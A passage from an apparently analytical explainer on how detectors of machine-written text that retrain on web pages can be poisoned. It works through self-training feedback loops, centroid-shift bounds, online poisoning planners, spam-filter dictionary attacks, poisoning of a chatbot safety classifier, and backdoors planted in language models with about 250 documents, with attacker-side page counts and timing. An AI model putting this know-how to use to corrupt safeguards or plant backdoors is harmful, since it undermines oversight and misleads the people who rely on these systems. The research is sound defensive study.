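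Emi and Spero's training method depends heavily on the cut-off. They first trained a detector on 360,000 documents, then ran it over their pool of human text and collected documents it flagged, which were false positives because all the text in the pool was human. They added these to the training data, up to 10,000 per type of text, along with a machine-written counterpart for each, and trained again. They repeated this as long as the detector improved. The false positive rate on human text kept out of training fell from 2.29% to 0.02%.

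The same method could do great harm on freshly scraped pages. In a pool of a million pages labelled human, 1% of which are really machine-written, a detector that flags 95% of machine text and 2.29% of human text would flag about 22,700 human pages and 9,500 machine-written ones. The method would treat all of them as false positives, even though about 30% were flagged correctly. The operator would then train the detector to classify those 9,500 machine-written pages as human.

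### Users and annotators

GPTZero lets users dispute its verdicts. Adam and colleagues group the disputed documents to find kinds of text that the detector handles badly, and use the results to decide what data to gather or generate next. A student who handed in a chatbot's essay has a reason to dispute a correct verdict, but the dispute affects what data the company collects and doesn't become a label. A pipeline that turned reports directly into labels would be much easier to manipulate, since one person can open many accounts. Spammers have sent Gmail false reports to try to manipulate it.

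Hired annotators are harder to manipulate in bulk. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that frequent ChatGPT users detect machine-written text accurately, but Ren and colleagues describe the task as hard for people on the scientific abstracts they used. Cost is the larger obstacle. If reading an article took three minutes, labelling the invented detector's 10,000 pages would take 500 hours every night. An operator could realistically pay for only a sample to be labelled, and would have to trust the annotators not to use a chatbot to do it.

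### Borrowing another detector's verdict

An existing detector can label 10,000 pages quickly. Researchers already use labels from one detector, Pangram, in place of known authorship when they need very recent text. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 American news and opinion articles from 10 and 11 November 2026, of which Pangram had marked 188 as AI and 812 as human. Such a test measures agreement with Pangram, so a detector that repeated all of Pangram's mistakes would get a perfect score.

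When a classifier takes its training labels from another detector, anyone who can fool that detector can influence the classifier. Ren and colleagues had an AI agent search for a rewriting prompt that would get machine text past the detector Pangram, and the share that Pangram detected fell from 96% to 27%. If a classifier took its labels from Pangram, most pages rewritten with that prompt would enter its training data labeled as human. This would poison the classifier even if the pages' writers had never heard of it.

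The operator could run two detectors on each page and keep only the pages on which they agree. Russell and colleagues compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 news articles. GPTZero agreed on 98.4% of the articles Pangram labeled human, but on only 78.4% of those it labeled AI. Discarding the disagreements would remove some wrong labels, but also many of the difficult pages that are most useful for training. Two detectors can also make the same mistakes. Visokay and colleagues left Pangram's commercial detector out of their main estimate because its errors were too similar to those of the open version.

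### Learning from its own verdicts

In self-training, the detector labels the new pages itself and then trains on those labels as if they were true. For an unlabelled page u, the label is

ŷ = f(u; θ(t))

where f is the detector with its current weights θ(t). Some methods accept a label only if the model is confident, for example at least 95% sure. Self-training is the most common form of semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones.

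A self-assigned label always matches the detector's prediction, so each step increases the detector's confidence in that prediction. If it gives a page a probability of 0.97 of being machine-written and labels it machine-written, the weight of every word on the page rises by 0.01 × (1 − 0.97), or 0.0003. These small steps also change the weights of words that are new to the detector, which can help it adapt to new vocabulary if the label is right.

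When a detector trains on a wrong label, it becomes more likely to repeat the error. A new language model could start this loop. If the invented detector caught only 3.8% of the new model's text, as Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors did with Muse-Glimmer's, and trained on its own verdicts, about 96 of every 100 pages by the new model would be labeled human the next night. Retraining would then make the detector miss even more of them. The loop can also produce false positives. Once the detector flags a columnist with an unusual style, it trains on that column as an example of machine writing and becomes more likely to flag the next one. Requiring high confidence removes only the errors made with low confidence.

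### Poisoning a self-trained model

An attacker can start such a loop on purpose. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, was the first to show this for semi-supervised learning, using image classifiers. The attacker wants the model to put a target image x* in the wrong class, but can only add images without labels. Adding the target alone fails, because the model simply gives it the correct label. So the attacker picks an image x′ that already has a label from the wrong class, and adds a series of blends between the two:

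x′(1 − α) + x*α, with α going from 0 to 1

The first blend is nearly identical to x′, so the model gives it the same label and trains on it. The next blend is close to the first, so it soon gets that label too. The remaining blends get the label in the same way, and finally so does the target. By then the decision boundary has moved to enclose all the blends and the target.

The attack worked when poisoned images made up only 0.1% of the unlabelled data. Comparable attacks on labelled data, in which every poisoned image has a correct label, needed about 1%. More accurate learning methods were easier to poison because they are better at passing labels from one example to similar ones. Carlini also found that monitoring how the model's predictions changed during training could separate the poisoned images from the clean ones.

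Later attacks plant hidden triggers through unlabelled data. *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (2024) cites an attack that succeeded 97% of the time with 0.2% of the samples poisoned. According to *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025), almost all current semi-supervised methods remain highly vulnerable to some attacks of this kind, and defences designed for labelled data work poorly or are hard to apply.

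For the hypothetical detector, 0.1% of a night's crawl is ten pages, but these percentages come from images and may not hold for text. Articles can't be averaged the way Carlini averaged pixels, but a content farm could try something similar by publishing a series of versions of a human-written article, each with one more sentence from a chatbot. There seems to be no published test of this on a text detector, and a filter for near-duplicates might stop it by removing some of the versions.

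In the closest experiments on text, Ren and colleagues showed that a detector can benefit from labelling its own data. Their method takes trusted human text and a batch of unlabelled text, estimates what share of the batch is human, labels the texts that look least human as machine-written, and retrains the detector. They tested it over three rounds against an opponent that kept improving its rewriting prompt. In the last round, the method caught 99% of the machine-written sentences, while an ordinary detector trained on labelled text from the earlier rounds caught 49.2%.

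Much of the difference from the loop described above comes from the trusted human text, which the detector has to keep classifying as human. Text from a single rewriting prompt is uniform enough to stand out from it. But the opponent in the main experiments only tried to get its own text past the detector, not to distort what the detector learned. An attacker might distort the training by filling a batch with human writing of a kind missing from the trusted set, such as one newspaper's house style, so that the detector learned to flag that kind of writing.

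Changes in human writing cause the same problem without an attacker. When Ren and colleagues tested for such changes, they reversed the method and used known machine text as the trusted set. The detector then handled newer human writing better but missed more machine text.

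## How poisoned examples move the weights

Once a planted page is in the training data with a label, its effect depends on the update rule, the detector's current prediction for that page, and the other pages that arrive around the same time. Researchers can calculate this effect by hand for simple detectors, but most of the evidence for neural networks comes from experiments.

### One page and its copies

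Under the logistic-regression rule, a page changes the weight of every word on it by η(y − p). Suppose the learning rate η is 0.1, the detector estimates a probability p of 0.5 that the page is machine-written, and the pipeline labels it machine-written, so y = 1. Each word's weight then rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05. Someone with a grudge against a newspaper could raise the weight of its name by putting the name on pages that will be labeled machine-written.

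Each additional copy of the same page changes the weights less, because the detector's prediction is already closer to the label. Suppose the page has 20 different words, each with a starting weight of 0. The detector adds up the weights and turns the sum s into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). After the first copy, the 20 weights are 0.05 each, so s = 1 and p = 0.73. The second copy adds only 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.027 to each weight, the third adds 0.018, the fourth 0.013 and the fifth 0.010. Five copies bring each weight to 0.118, and a hundred copies bring it to about 0.27, when the prediction nearly matches the label.

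An attacker gains more from a hundred different pages. If each one surrounds the newspaper's name with words that the detector associates with human writing, so that p is back at 0.5, the name's weight rises by another 0.05 each time. A hundred such pages would give the name a weight of 5, enough to move an otherwise undecided article from p = 0.5 to p = 0.993. Each page is harder to write than the last, because its other words have to cancel out the name's growing weight.

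Each honest page that contains the name and is labeled "human" lowers the name's weight by 0.1 × p, and the newspaper publishes such pages daily. The attack is therefore easier with words that few honest pages contain.

### A detector built on a running average

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how far an attacker can move the centroid of a simpler kind of detector. The detector treats each item as a point in space, and the centroid is the average of the points it has learned from. It flags anything farther than a fixed radius r from the centroid and learns only from items it accepts. Security software uses such detectors to spot unusual network traffic. A text version would average human-written articles and flag any text too far from that average.

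The attacker wants the detector to accept one item that lies outside the radius, and can add points but not change anyone else's. The best planted point lies on the line from the centroid to that item, at the edge of the accepted region. The detector would reject a point farther out, and a point closer to the centroid would move it less. Each planted point moves the centroid and the accepted region a little towards the target, so the next planted point can lie a little farther out.

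The size of each pull depends on the detector's memory. Suppose it started with n honest points and remembers everything. The k-th planted point is then one of n + k, so it moves the centroid by 1/(n + k) of a radius. After i planted points, the total shift D, measured in radii, is

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

An attacker must plant at least n(e^D − 1) points to cause a shift of D, so the number of points needed grows exponentially with the distance. Nelson and Joseph found this in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov later gave a new proof.

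Now suppose that the detector has a fixed window of n points. In the version that is easiest to analyse, it makes room for each new point by removing one point's worth of the current average. Every planted point then moves the centroid by 1/n of a radius, however many came before it, and

D = i/n

The table shows what this means for n = 10,000.

| Shift | Planted points, full memory | Planted points, fixed window |
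|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 17,200 | 10,000 |
| 2 radii | 63,900 | 20,000 |
| 3 radii | 190,900 | 30,000 |

Most real pipelines drop their oldest data instead. Kloft and Laskov treat this as essentially the same case. The shift does still grow linearly in the long run, but the attacker needs fewer points, because at first each planted point replaces a legitimate one from around the original centre, which removes some of the pull backwards. By the same kind of calculation, a shift of three radii takes only about 17,000 points. The shift also grew linearly when Kloft and Laskov simulated a window that drops the old point nearest to the new one, although this rule might be expected to keep the memory varied. In data with many dimensions, the shift grew faster than under the simple rule. Text usually has many dimensions, since each word can be one.

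Full memory defeats the purpose of retraining, even though it seems safer. Each new honest point also has a weight of only 1/(n + k), so a detector that keeps all its past data adapts to drift more and more slowly.

### When honest pages pull back

So far the attacker has supplied every new point. On the open web, honest pages keep arriving too, and they change the result completely. Let ν be the attacker's share of the new points, and take the simple fixed window again. With probability ν, the next point is planted and moves the centroid forward by 1/n of a radius. With probability 1 − ν, it is honest. Honest points lie around the original centre on average, a distance D behind the centroid, so an honest point pulls the centroid back by D/n on average. The expected change per point is therefore

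(ν − (1 − ν)D) / n

This is positive at first and shrinks as D grows. It reaches zero at

D = ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can expect to shift the centroid by at most 0.053 radii, even after years. With n = 10,000, half of that shift takes about 7,300 new points, about 365 of them planted by the attacker. An attacker who controls all the data can shift the centroid by three radii with 30,000 points, but one with partial control can't expect to move it that far without supplying 75% of the data.

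This ceiling depends above all on the assumption that honest data do not drift. Kloft and Laskov draw every honest point independently from one fixed distribution, centred where the detector started. If the honest average moves by m radii towards the attacker's target, honest points pull the centroid towards m instead of back to zero, and the expected shift levels off at m + ν/(1 − ν). With m = 0.1 and ν = 5%, that is about 0.153 radii. The attacker may then get an item accepted that was previously too far away, without adding any more data than before. An operator who measured the shift would also have trouble telling how much of it the attack caused.

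The proof's other assumptions matter less. It assumes that the attacker knows the detector and its current state exactly, which favors the attacker. It also assumes that the detector accepts every honest point, which favors the operator, because a shifted centroid leaves some honest points outside the radius, where they can no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov dropped this second assumption in another proof, where the operator stops the learning and restores a safe version once false positives pass a set rate. With that rate at 0.5%, the ceiling for an attacker who supplies 5% of the points rises only from 0.053 to about 0.058.

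### A test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested these results on 2,950 harmless requests to web servers, recorded at a German research institute, and 69 attacks of 20 types from Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit. The detector represented each request by its three-byte sequences.

In the first test, the attacker controlled all new data and the detector had a window of 250 requests. The shift grew roughly linearly, about half as fast as with the simple fixed window. Even so, the attacker needed to plant requests equal to at most 35% of the window to get an attack accepted, because the attacks started only slightly outside the radius.

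For the limited attacker, Kloft and Laskov measured how far each type of attack lay beyond the edge and calculated the share of traffic needed to cover that distance. The distances ranged from 0.058 to 0.179 radii, and the shares from 5.5% to 15.2%. When they simulated the attack that needed the largest share, it failed with 14% of the traffic under the attacker's control and succeeded with 16%, consistent with the calculated 15.2%.

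If the invented text detector worked this way and faced targets at the same distances, an attacker would have to supply between 550 and 1,520 of its 10,000 pages every night. The 100 pages from the earlier example would shift it by about 0.01 radii, too little for even the nearest target. But these distances come from web requests, and a carefully edited machine-written article might lie much closer to the edge.

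The formulas also don't apply directly to a detector that learns from labels, where a planted page deep inside the wrong class can move the weights a lot. The only cap in the logistic-regression rule is that no page can change a word's weight by more than η. The effect of memory does carry over, because a running average is a form of gradient descent. Each step moves the centroid a fraction of the way to the new point, and that fraction is the learning rate. Full memory corresponds to a learning rate that shrinks over time, and the simple fixed window corresponds to a constant one.

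### Choosing when to strike

The attacker's best move against the running average is the same at every step. Against other detectors, the attacker can do better by acting early, waiting, or accepting a setback now for an advantage later. Several researchers have therefore treated poisoning as a planning problem, in which the attacker chooses a whole sequence of changes to a data stream.

Wang and Chaudhuri assume that the attacker knows the entire stream of training examples in advance. Their program estimates how a small change to one example would affect the attacker's goal through all the later updates, adjusts the example in the most harmful direction, and repeats. They tested it on linear classifiers for four datasets, including a collection of spam and legitimate email. In one version the attacker cared only about the final classifier, and in the other the attacker wanted errors throughout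 the stream.

The best time to change examples depended on the attacker's goal and the learning rate. With a constant or slowly falling learning rate, the attacker who cared only about the final classifier did best by changing examples near the end, because earlier changes would have faded. They fade partly because the regulariser shrinks every weight a little at each step. With Wang and Chaudhuri's regularisation strength of 0.4 and an illustrative learning rate of 0.01, each step removes 0.4% of what remains of a planted example's effect on the weights, so half of it is gone after about 173 steps. The attacker who wanted errors throughout mostly did better by changing examples near the start, in some cases with further changes spread over the rest of the stream.

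When the learning rate fell quickly, in proportion to 1/t at step t, both attackers chose to poison the earliest examples, and the attacks did more damage than at the other rates. A rate that falls quickly gives early examples great influence, so it protects a detector with a long clean history and endangers one that has just begun to learn from the web. Kloft and Laskov's full-memory detector has a similar learning rate but is the hardest to move, because their attacker arrives after n honest points.

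Different attackers have these two goals. Someone who wants one batch of articles to pass on a particular day needs only that morning's version of the classifier to fail, so planting pages shortly before works best. A content farm that publishes daily needs every version to fail.

In practice, no attacker knows the whole data stream in advance. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) models an attacker who knows only the update rule, the current model and the examples so far, and who can alter each new example as it arrives. The attacker incurs a penalty for every alteration and for every step at which the model is far from the attacker's target. To choose an alteration, the attacker simulates future examples by sampling from past ones and plans the sequence of alterations with the lowest total penalty. The attacker carries out only the first alteration, then plans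 again when the next example arrives. Engineers call this method model predictive control.

In a small test, the model estimated the centres of two groups of numbers, at −1 and +1, while the attacker tried to drive its estimates to −3 and +3. Over 500 steps, the attacker's total score, where lower is better, was 3,643 without an attack, 1,265 with the planner and 1,256 for an attacker who knew the future. Not knowing the future therefore raised the score by less than 1%. On ten tasks with real data, the planner matched the attacker who knew the future in all seven cases where it could plan 80 steps ahead, and fell short in the three where it planned only 20.

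The successful attackers made large alterations at first to push the model quickly to the target, after which small alterations were enough to hold it there. Large alterations count against an attacker's score, so in several tests these attackers scored worse over the first 50 or so steps than if they had done nothing. An attacker that considered only its score at the current step never made the large early alterations and did barely better than no attack.

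In *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023), Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti studied an attacker who alters labels rather than examples. One model, the teacher, supplies correct labels to a second model, the student, which learns from them. The attacker sits between the two and replaces each correct label y with a mixture of y and the label y* that the attacker would prefer:

(1 − a)y + a·y*

Setting a = 0 leaves the label unchanged, and a = 1 replaces it completely. Larger alterations carry a larger penalty, scaled by C. For a linear model that learns from very large batches, the student converges to a point 1/(1 + C) of the way from the teacher to the attacker's target.

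If the attacker wants to reverse every prediction, the target's weights are the teacher's with the opposite sign. A student that has moved a fraction d of the way from the teacher to the target has the teacher's weights multiplied by 1 − 2d. Until d reaches one half, the weights shrink but keep their signs, so every prediction remains correct. Past one half, all the weights change sign, which reverses every prediction, and accuracy drops at once from 100% to zero. Margiotta and colleagues found the same kind of collapse beyond a critical attack strength in tests on images, with both linear models and neural networks. The detector's past accuracy could therefore give little warning of a collapse.

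Small batches helped the attacker. At C = 1, the formula puts the student 75% of the way to the target with batches of one, 56% with batches of eight, and 50% with very large batches. This calculation makes the attacker use the same a for a whole batch, so only with a batch of one can the attacker tailor a to each example. If the attacker can set a separately for each label, larger batches no longer help the student.

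Zhang, Zhu and Lessard's short-sighted attacker did badly, but Margiotta and colleagues' did almost as well as an attacker who knew the future. Both short-sighted attackers look only one step ahead. Margiotta and colleagues' attacker, however, gives the harm at that step a large weight, tuned in advance to represent all the harm that will follow. With that adjustment, simple calculations that need little computing power can replace most of the planning.

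These results suggest that an attacker gains little from knowing future data, at least when the data do not drift, as all three papers assume. Access to other people's data matters more. The attacker in Zhang, Zhu and Lessard's paper can alter every example, as can the attacker in most of Margiotta and colleagues' analysis, but someone who publishes web pages controls only those pages. Margiotta and colleagues calculated one case in which the attacker can alter only a share ρ of each batch. For large batches, the student then settles 1/(1 + C/ρ) of the way to the target. At C = 1, an attacker who can alter every example moves the student halfway to the target, and one who can alter 5% of each batch moves it 4.8% of the way.

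### Whether later clean data removes the poison

In a word-based detector, how long the damage lasts depends on how often the word appears in later pages. Suppose a planted page has raised a word's weight by 0.05. If the detector gives p = 0.1 to an honest human page containing the word, that page lowers the weight by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so about five such pages undo the damage. If no later page contains the word, its gradient is zero and the 0.05 stays unless a regulariser shrinks it. The weight of a common word therefore recovers quickly, but the name of an obscure diet supplement could keep its planted weight for months.

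A neural network uses the same weights for many inputs, so later training on other material can erase the effect of the poison, but the poison can also damage what the network has learned about other inputs. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues tested both possibilities with image classifiers in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025). They split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into five tasks of two classes each, and trained a network on one task after another without storing any old images. They used Learning without Forgetting, a method that penalizes changes in the network's outputs for earlier classes.

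The attacker in these experiments can alter the training images of only one task and knows nothing about the model or the other tasks. In the most damaging version for CIFAR-10, Pawlak and colleagues blurred every training image in one of the third task's two classes and left all labels correct. The network could then tell the two classes apart by the blur, without learning much about what the objects looked like. The researchers next trained it on two clean tasks. The table gives its accuracy on clean test images.

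| Test images | No poisoning | Third task poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Third task, right after training on it | 67.2% | 45.8% |
| Third task, after all five tasks | 50.2% | 41.9% |
| First two tasks, after all five | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Last two tasks, after all five | 63.9% | 50.2% |
| All tasks, after all five | 60.5% | 46.0% |

Training on two clean tasks afterwards did not undo the poisoning. The accuracy gap between the poisoned and unpoisoned networks on the third task narrowed from 21.4 to 8.3 points, but only because the unpoisoned network forgot more of that task than the poisoned one did. The damage also spread to classes the attacker had not altered, including classes learned afterwards from clean images. When Pawlak and colleagues blurred both classes instead of one, overall accuracy fell only to 57.8%, probably because the network could no longer use blur as a shortcut to tell the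 classes apart.

The damage spread because the network learned the tasks one at a time. When a network trained on all ten classes together, the same blurred images cut its accuracy on the poisoned pair from 93.6% to 46.2% but left the other eight classes unharmed. Storing old images also limited the spread. With 2,000 of them mixed into later training, poisoning the third task hardly changed accuracy on the others. Pawlak and colleagues warn that this result overstates how well the method works, because only one task was poisoned and all the images stored from earlier tasks were certain to be clean. An operator who stores old web pages can't be sure that they are clean.

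The attack also had to poison a very large share of the data in its task. In experiments on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the poisoned task made up 10% of all training data. Blurring every image in half of that task's classes lowered final accuracy from 48.8% to 39.9%. Blurring 80% of the images in those classes lowered accuracy much less, so even a modest number of clean examples counteracted much of the attack.

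A detector of machine-written text trains on the same two classes every night, so it can relearn from each clean batch what the poison damaged. Pawlak and colleagues' network couldn't do this because it never trained on its old classes again. An attacker with 1% of a night's pages is also far from controlling nearly all examples of human writing. But the same attacker might well supply nearly all the pages about one obscure product, which would be closer to the conditions of the experiment.

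Some poisoned data plants a backdoor, a hidden association that makes a model misbehave only when an input contains a certain trigger, such as an odd phrase. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) reports that ordinary backdoors fade as a network learns from new data, because the training changes the weights they depend on. It also describes two attacks designed to last. One alters how the loss is calculated during training, which someone who can only publish pages probably can't do. The other places the backdoor during a single task, in the parts of the network that later training changes least.

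An attacker can also keep publishing poisoned pages. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analysed methods that learn from a sequence of datasets while a penalty keeps the new weights close to the old ones. If the attacker poisons only a limited number of datasets, however long the sequence grows, a defender who compares successive updates can still guarantee that the model approaches the best possible one. If the attacker poisons a fixed fraction of the datasets and shifts the data in a consistent direction, in some cases no penalty can guarantee this. The defender can't distinguish the planted shift from real changes in the data, so any penalty strong enough to block the shift also stops the model from learning those changes.

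The damage can stay bounded even without a guarantee. Kloft and Laskov's centroid never returns to its original place while the attacker keeps supplying 5% of the data, but its expected shift stays below 0.053 radii. Whether a lasting shift of that size causes errors depends on how many texts lie close to the detector's boundary.

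## Which errors poisoning causes, and how many pages it takes

A shift in a detector matters only if it changes the detector's verdicts, and researchers have counted such changes since early spam filters. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads, by sending it mail that it would train on. Their attacker could write anything in the body of a message but couldn't choose the headers, and the filter always trained on the attacker's messages as spam. Even so, 101 attack messages among 10,000 made the filter misclassify so much legitimate mail that most users would have been no better off keeping it.

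### Blocking legitimate mail

SpamBayes learns by counting. For each word, it takes S, the share of spam messages that contain the word, and L, the share of legitimate messages that contain it. The word's raw score is

S / (S + L)

A word scores 0 if it appears only in legitimate mail and 1 if it appears only in spam. The filter moves the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, combines the scores furthest from that value in each message, and marks the message as spam, legitimate or unsure.

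In the broad attack, each message contained an entire dictionary. Suppose a filter learned from 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and the word "orchard" appears in five of the legitimate messages and in no spam. Its raw score is 0. After 101 dictionary messages, the share of spam containing the word (S) is 101/5,101, or about 2%, while the share of legitimate messages containing it (L) is still 0.1%, so the score rises to 0.95. The score of a more common word, found in 100 legitimate messages and ten spam messages, rises from 0.09 to 0.52. The attacker needs to send only 1% of the mail because most words appear in far less than 1% of it.

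Poisoning a spam filter with the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups did more damage than using an English dictionary of 98,568 words, because the Usenet list included slang and common misspellings. Almost all the new errors were misclassified legitimate mail, and the filter caught spam about as well as before. A spammer could still profit if annoyed users switched the filter off.

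The 1% figure counts messages, but the attack messages were very long. Together, 204 of them contained 6.4 to 7 times as many words as all the other mail combined. By the same proportions, the 101 messages held about three quarters of the words in the training data.

A single dictionary page would make the logistic-regression detector from the earlier examples more likely to label ordinary articles machine-written. Suppose the detector gives a page of 90,000 different words a probability of 0.5 of being machine-written, the pipeline labels it machine-written, and the learning rate is 0.01. The weight of every word on the page rises by 0.005. The score of an ordinary article with 300 different words then rises by 1.5, which moves its probability from 0.1 to 0.33. A second copy of the page adds almost nothing, because the detector now gives that page a probability of almost 1. Real detectors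 are less exposed to this trick, because many adjust for a text's length, and RoBERTa-base reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time.

Nelson and colleagues' focused attack targeted one legitimate message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guessed some of the words it would contain and sent spam full of them. The test used a filter trained on 5,000 messages and 20 randomly chosen targets. When the attacker guessed each word with a probability of 50%, 100 attack messages made the filter mark 32% of the targets as spam or unsure. With 300 attack messages, about 6% of the mail, guessing only 30% of the words changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets. Partial guesses work because the guessed words' spam scores rise a lot while the other words' scores fall only slightly. An attacker targeting a local newspaper would find its vocabulary easy to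 guess, since the names of its town and reporters appear in every issue.

### The dispute over Bayesian poisoning

Before these experiments, companies had argued for years about whether anyone could poison a filter like SpamBayes in practice. People called such an attack Bayesian poisoning, after Bayes' rule, which these filters use. Graham-Cumming (2006) noticed in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that each company's opinion favored the kind of filter it sold. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, said poisoning worked. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian one, said spammers often tried it but had little success. Graham-Cumming also had a stake, as a developer of the Bayesian filter POPFile.

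Much of the argument was about evasion, because it concerned adding innocent words to spam to get it past a filter. But some of the tests Graham-Cumming reviewed did change what a filter learned. In 2004, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. The share of flagged messages that were actually spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another, so the filter was blocking more legitimate mail.

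Graham-Cumming's own test tried to cause the opposite error, letting spam through. His filter learned from its own verdicts, and he fed it spam messages that each contained one random eight-letter word, to dilute the scores of the words in real spam. After 341,700 of these messages, 101 of 3,417 real spam messages got through, up from about seven. The attack messages made up 97% of everything the filter had processed. He concluded that Bayesian poisoning was real but either impractical or easy to defeat. He cited no measurements from filters in everyday use, and the evidence that spammers were sending Gmail false reports came later.

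An attacker with 1% of the mail could ruin SpamBayes by causing false positives, while one with 97% could get only 3% of spam past Graham-Cumming's filter. The filters differed somewhat, but most of the gap comes from how the messages were labeled. A message that the filter learns as spam raises the score of every word in it but can lower the scores of other words only by dilution. To get spam through using few messages, an attacker needs the filter to learn those messages as legitimate. Nelson and colleagues ruled out such messages for their attacker but expected them to be more powerful.

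False negatives may well be easier to cause than false positives in a detector that learns from the web. Google's phishing pipeline labeled pages as harmless by default, and labeling by site does much the same for pages on trusted sites, so planted pages mostly get the harmless label. An attacker who wants false positives has to get harmless-looking text labeled as machine-written, for instance by publishing it on a site that the operator already treats as a content farm.

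### False positives on chosen subjects

Neural classifiers can make the same kind of error on much narrower targets. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) poisoned a safety classifier, which flags harmful requests to a chatbot. Such a classifier needs quick updates whenever users find a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to break its rules. In a method called Rapid Response, which Anthropic has adopted for some of its safeguards, a language model writes variants of each new jailbreak and the classifier trains on them. The poisoned examples therefore came from user submissions, not web pages.

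Huang and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama Guard with 12 billion weights on 3,000 generated variants, all labeled unsafe, and 3,000 harmless requests. In each attack they poisoned 1% of this data, then asked the classifier to judge harmless exam questions. When they targeted professional law, it flagged 98% of the law questions as unsafe. The figure was 96% for econometrics, 75% for international law, 73% for machine learning and 47% for high-school biology. The average was 77.8% for targeted subjects and 4.7% for subjects the attack didn't target. An unpoisoned classifier flagged almost none of the questions.

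Poisoning could also target a format or a name. Poisoning aimed at multiple-choice questions made the classifier flag all of them and about 22% of the same questions in plain text. When the target was the name ChatGPT, the classifier flagged 95% of harmless requests that mentioned it and fewer than 12% of those that mentioned Claude or Gemini. This resembles the grudge against a newspaper, since text is flagged for mentioning the target, whatever else it says.

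Huang and colleagues also attacked ordinary requests in general. With 5% of the data poisoned, the classifier flagged between 39% and 50% of harmless requests from four collections, compared with 0.8% to 3.2% without poisoning. An operator would notice that within hours. Even the average of 4.7% from the attacks on single subjects might attract attention, because it would be a large increase for a detector that normally flags 1% of human text. The effects varied between attacks, and poisoning aimed at econometrics spilled over into other subjects, probably because they share ideas and vocabulary with it.

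Eighteen of the 900 submissions were enough to poison 1% of the data, because generating variants turned each submission into about three training examples. If the classifier had trained on the submissions themselves, the same 18 would have made up about 0.5% of a training set of 3,900. The variants roughly tripled the number of bad examples but only doubled their share, because the honest submissions were multiplied too.

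Operators of text detectors, such as Pangram, generate training examples too. If the operator of the invented detector asked a chatbot for five variants of every article the detector missed, 20 planted articles could become 100 training examples. Variants that keep the planted feature but change the surrounding words would probably also help an attacker more than identical copies would, for the reason given earlier for logistic regression.

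It's less clear how much of the 77.8% would carry over to the invented detector. Its nightly batch of 10,000 pages is about as large as Huang and colleagues' training set, so 100 planted pages might have a similar effect if the operator trained on that batch alone. If the operator trained on a 90-day window instead, the same pages would be 0.011% of the data.

### Share or number

That last comparison doesn't hold for backdoor attacks, because it assumes that an attacker needs ten times as many pages to poison a dataset ten times as large. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents could plant a backdoor in a language model, almost regardless of how much clean text the model was trained on.

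Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in several hundred random tokens. This was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase but write normally otherwise. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

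A detector is more like the finished models that Souly and colleagues trained further on smaller datasets. In those experiments, the backdoor made a chatbot answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed. But 250 isn't always enough. In *SilentCall* (2026), which reports 161 training runs on a different backdoor, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, however much clean data was used.

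The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them shared a batch, perhaps because the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. Pages planted on the web would usually be spread across batches anyway. If the invented detector shuffles its nightly crawl into batches of eight, 100 planted pages fall into about 97 of the 1,250 batches.

Clean text doesn't dilute a backdoor because none of it contains the trigger, although in Souly and colleagues' tests, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Clean text does much more to counteract an attack on a detector's general boundary. If a content farm wants all machine-written articles to pass as human, every correctly labelled machine-written article counteracts the poisoning, and a bigger crawl brings in more of them.

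Most attacks fall between these extremes, and the planted share of all pages is less informative than the planted share of pages with the relevant feature. The table gives this second share for 250 planted pages added to different amounts of honest data.

| Feature that the planted pages share | 10,000 honest pages (one night) | 900,000 (90 days) | 3.65 million (one year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trigger phrase found on no honest page | 100% | 100% | 100% |
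| A name found on 1 in 10,000 honest pages | 99.6% | 74% | 41% |
| A subject that 1 in 100 honest pages covers | 71% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| A style found on half of honest pages | 4.8% | 0.06% | 0.01% |

The seller of an obscure diet supplement is near the top of this table, and the content farm is at the bottom. The seller can also use a trigger phrase, because they write the articles that have to pass and can put it in each one. Someone who wants a newspaper's articles flagged can't make its reporters use a trigger, so that attacker has to poison a feature the articles already have, such as the paper's name.

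When poison is meant to do general damage, its share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different shares of poisoned text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. They used larger shares than studies of backdoors do, and found that the damage Δ approximately followed a power law:

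Δ ≈ C·ε^a

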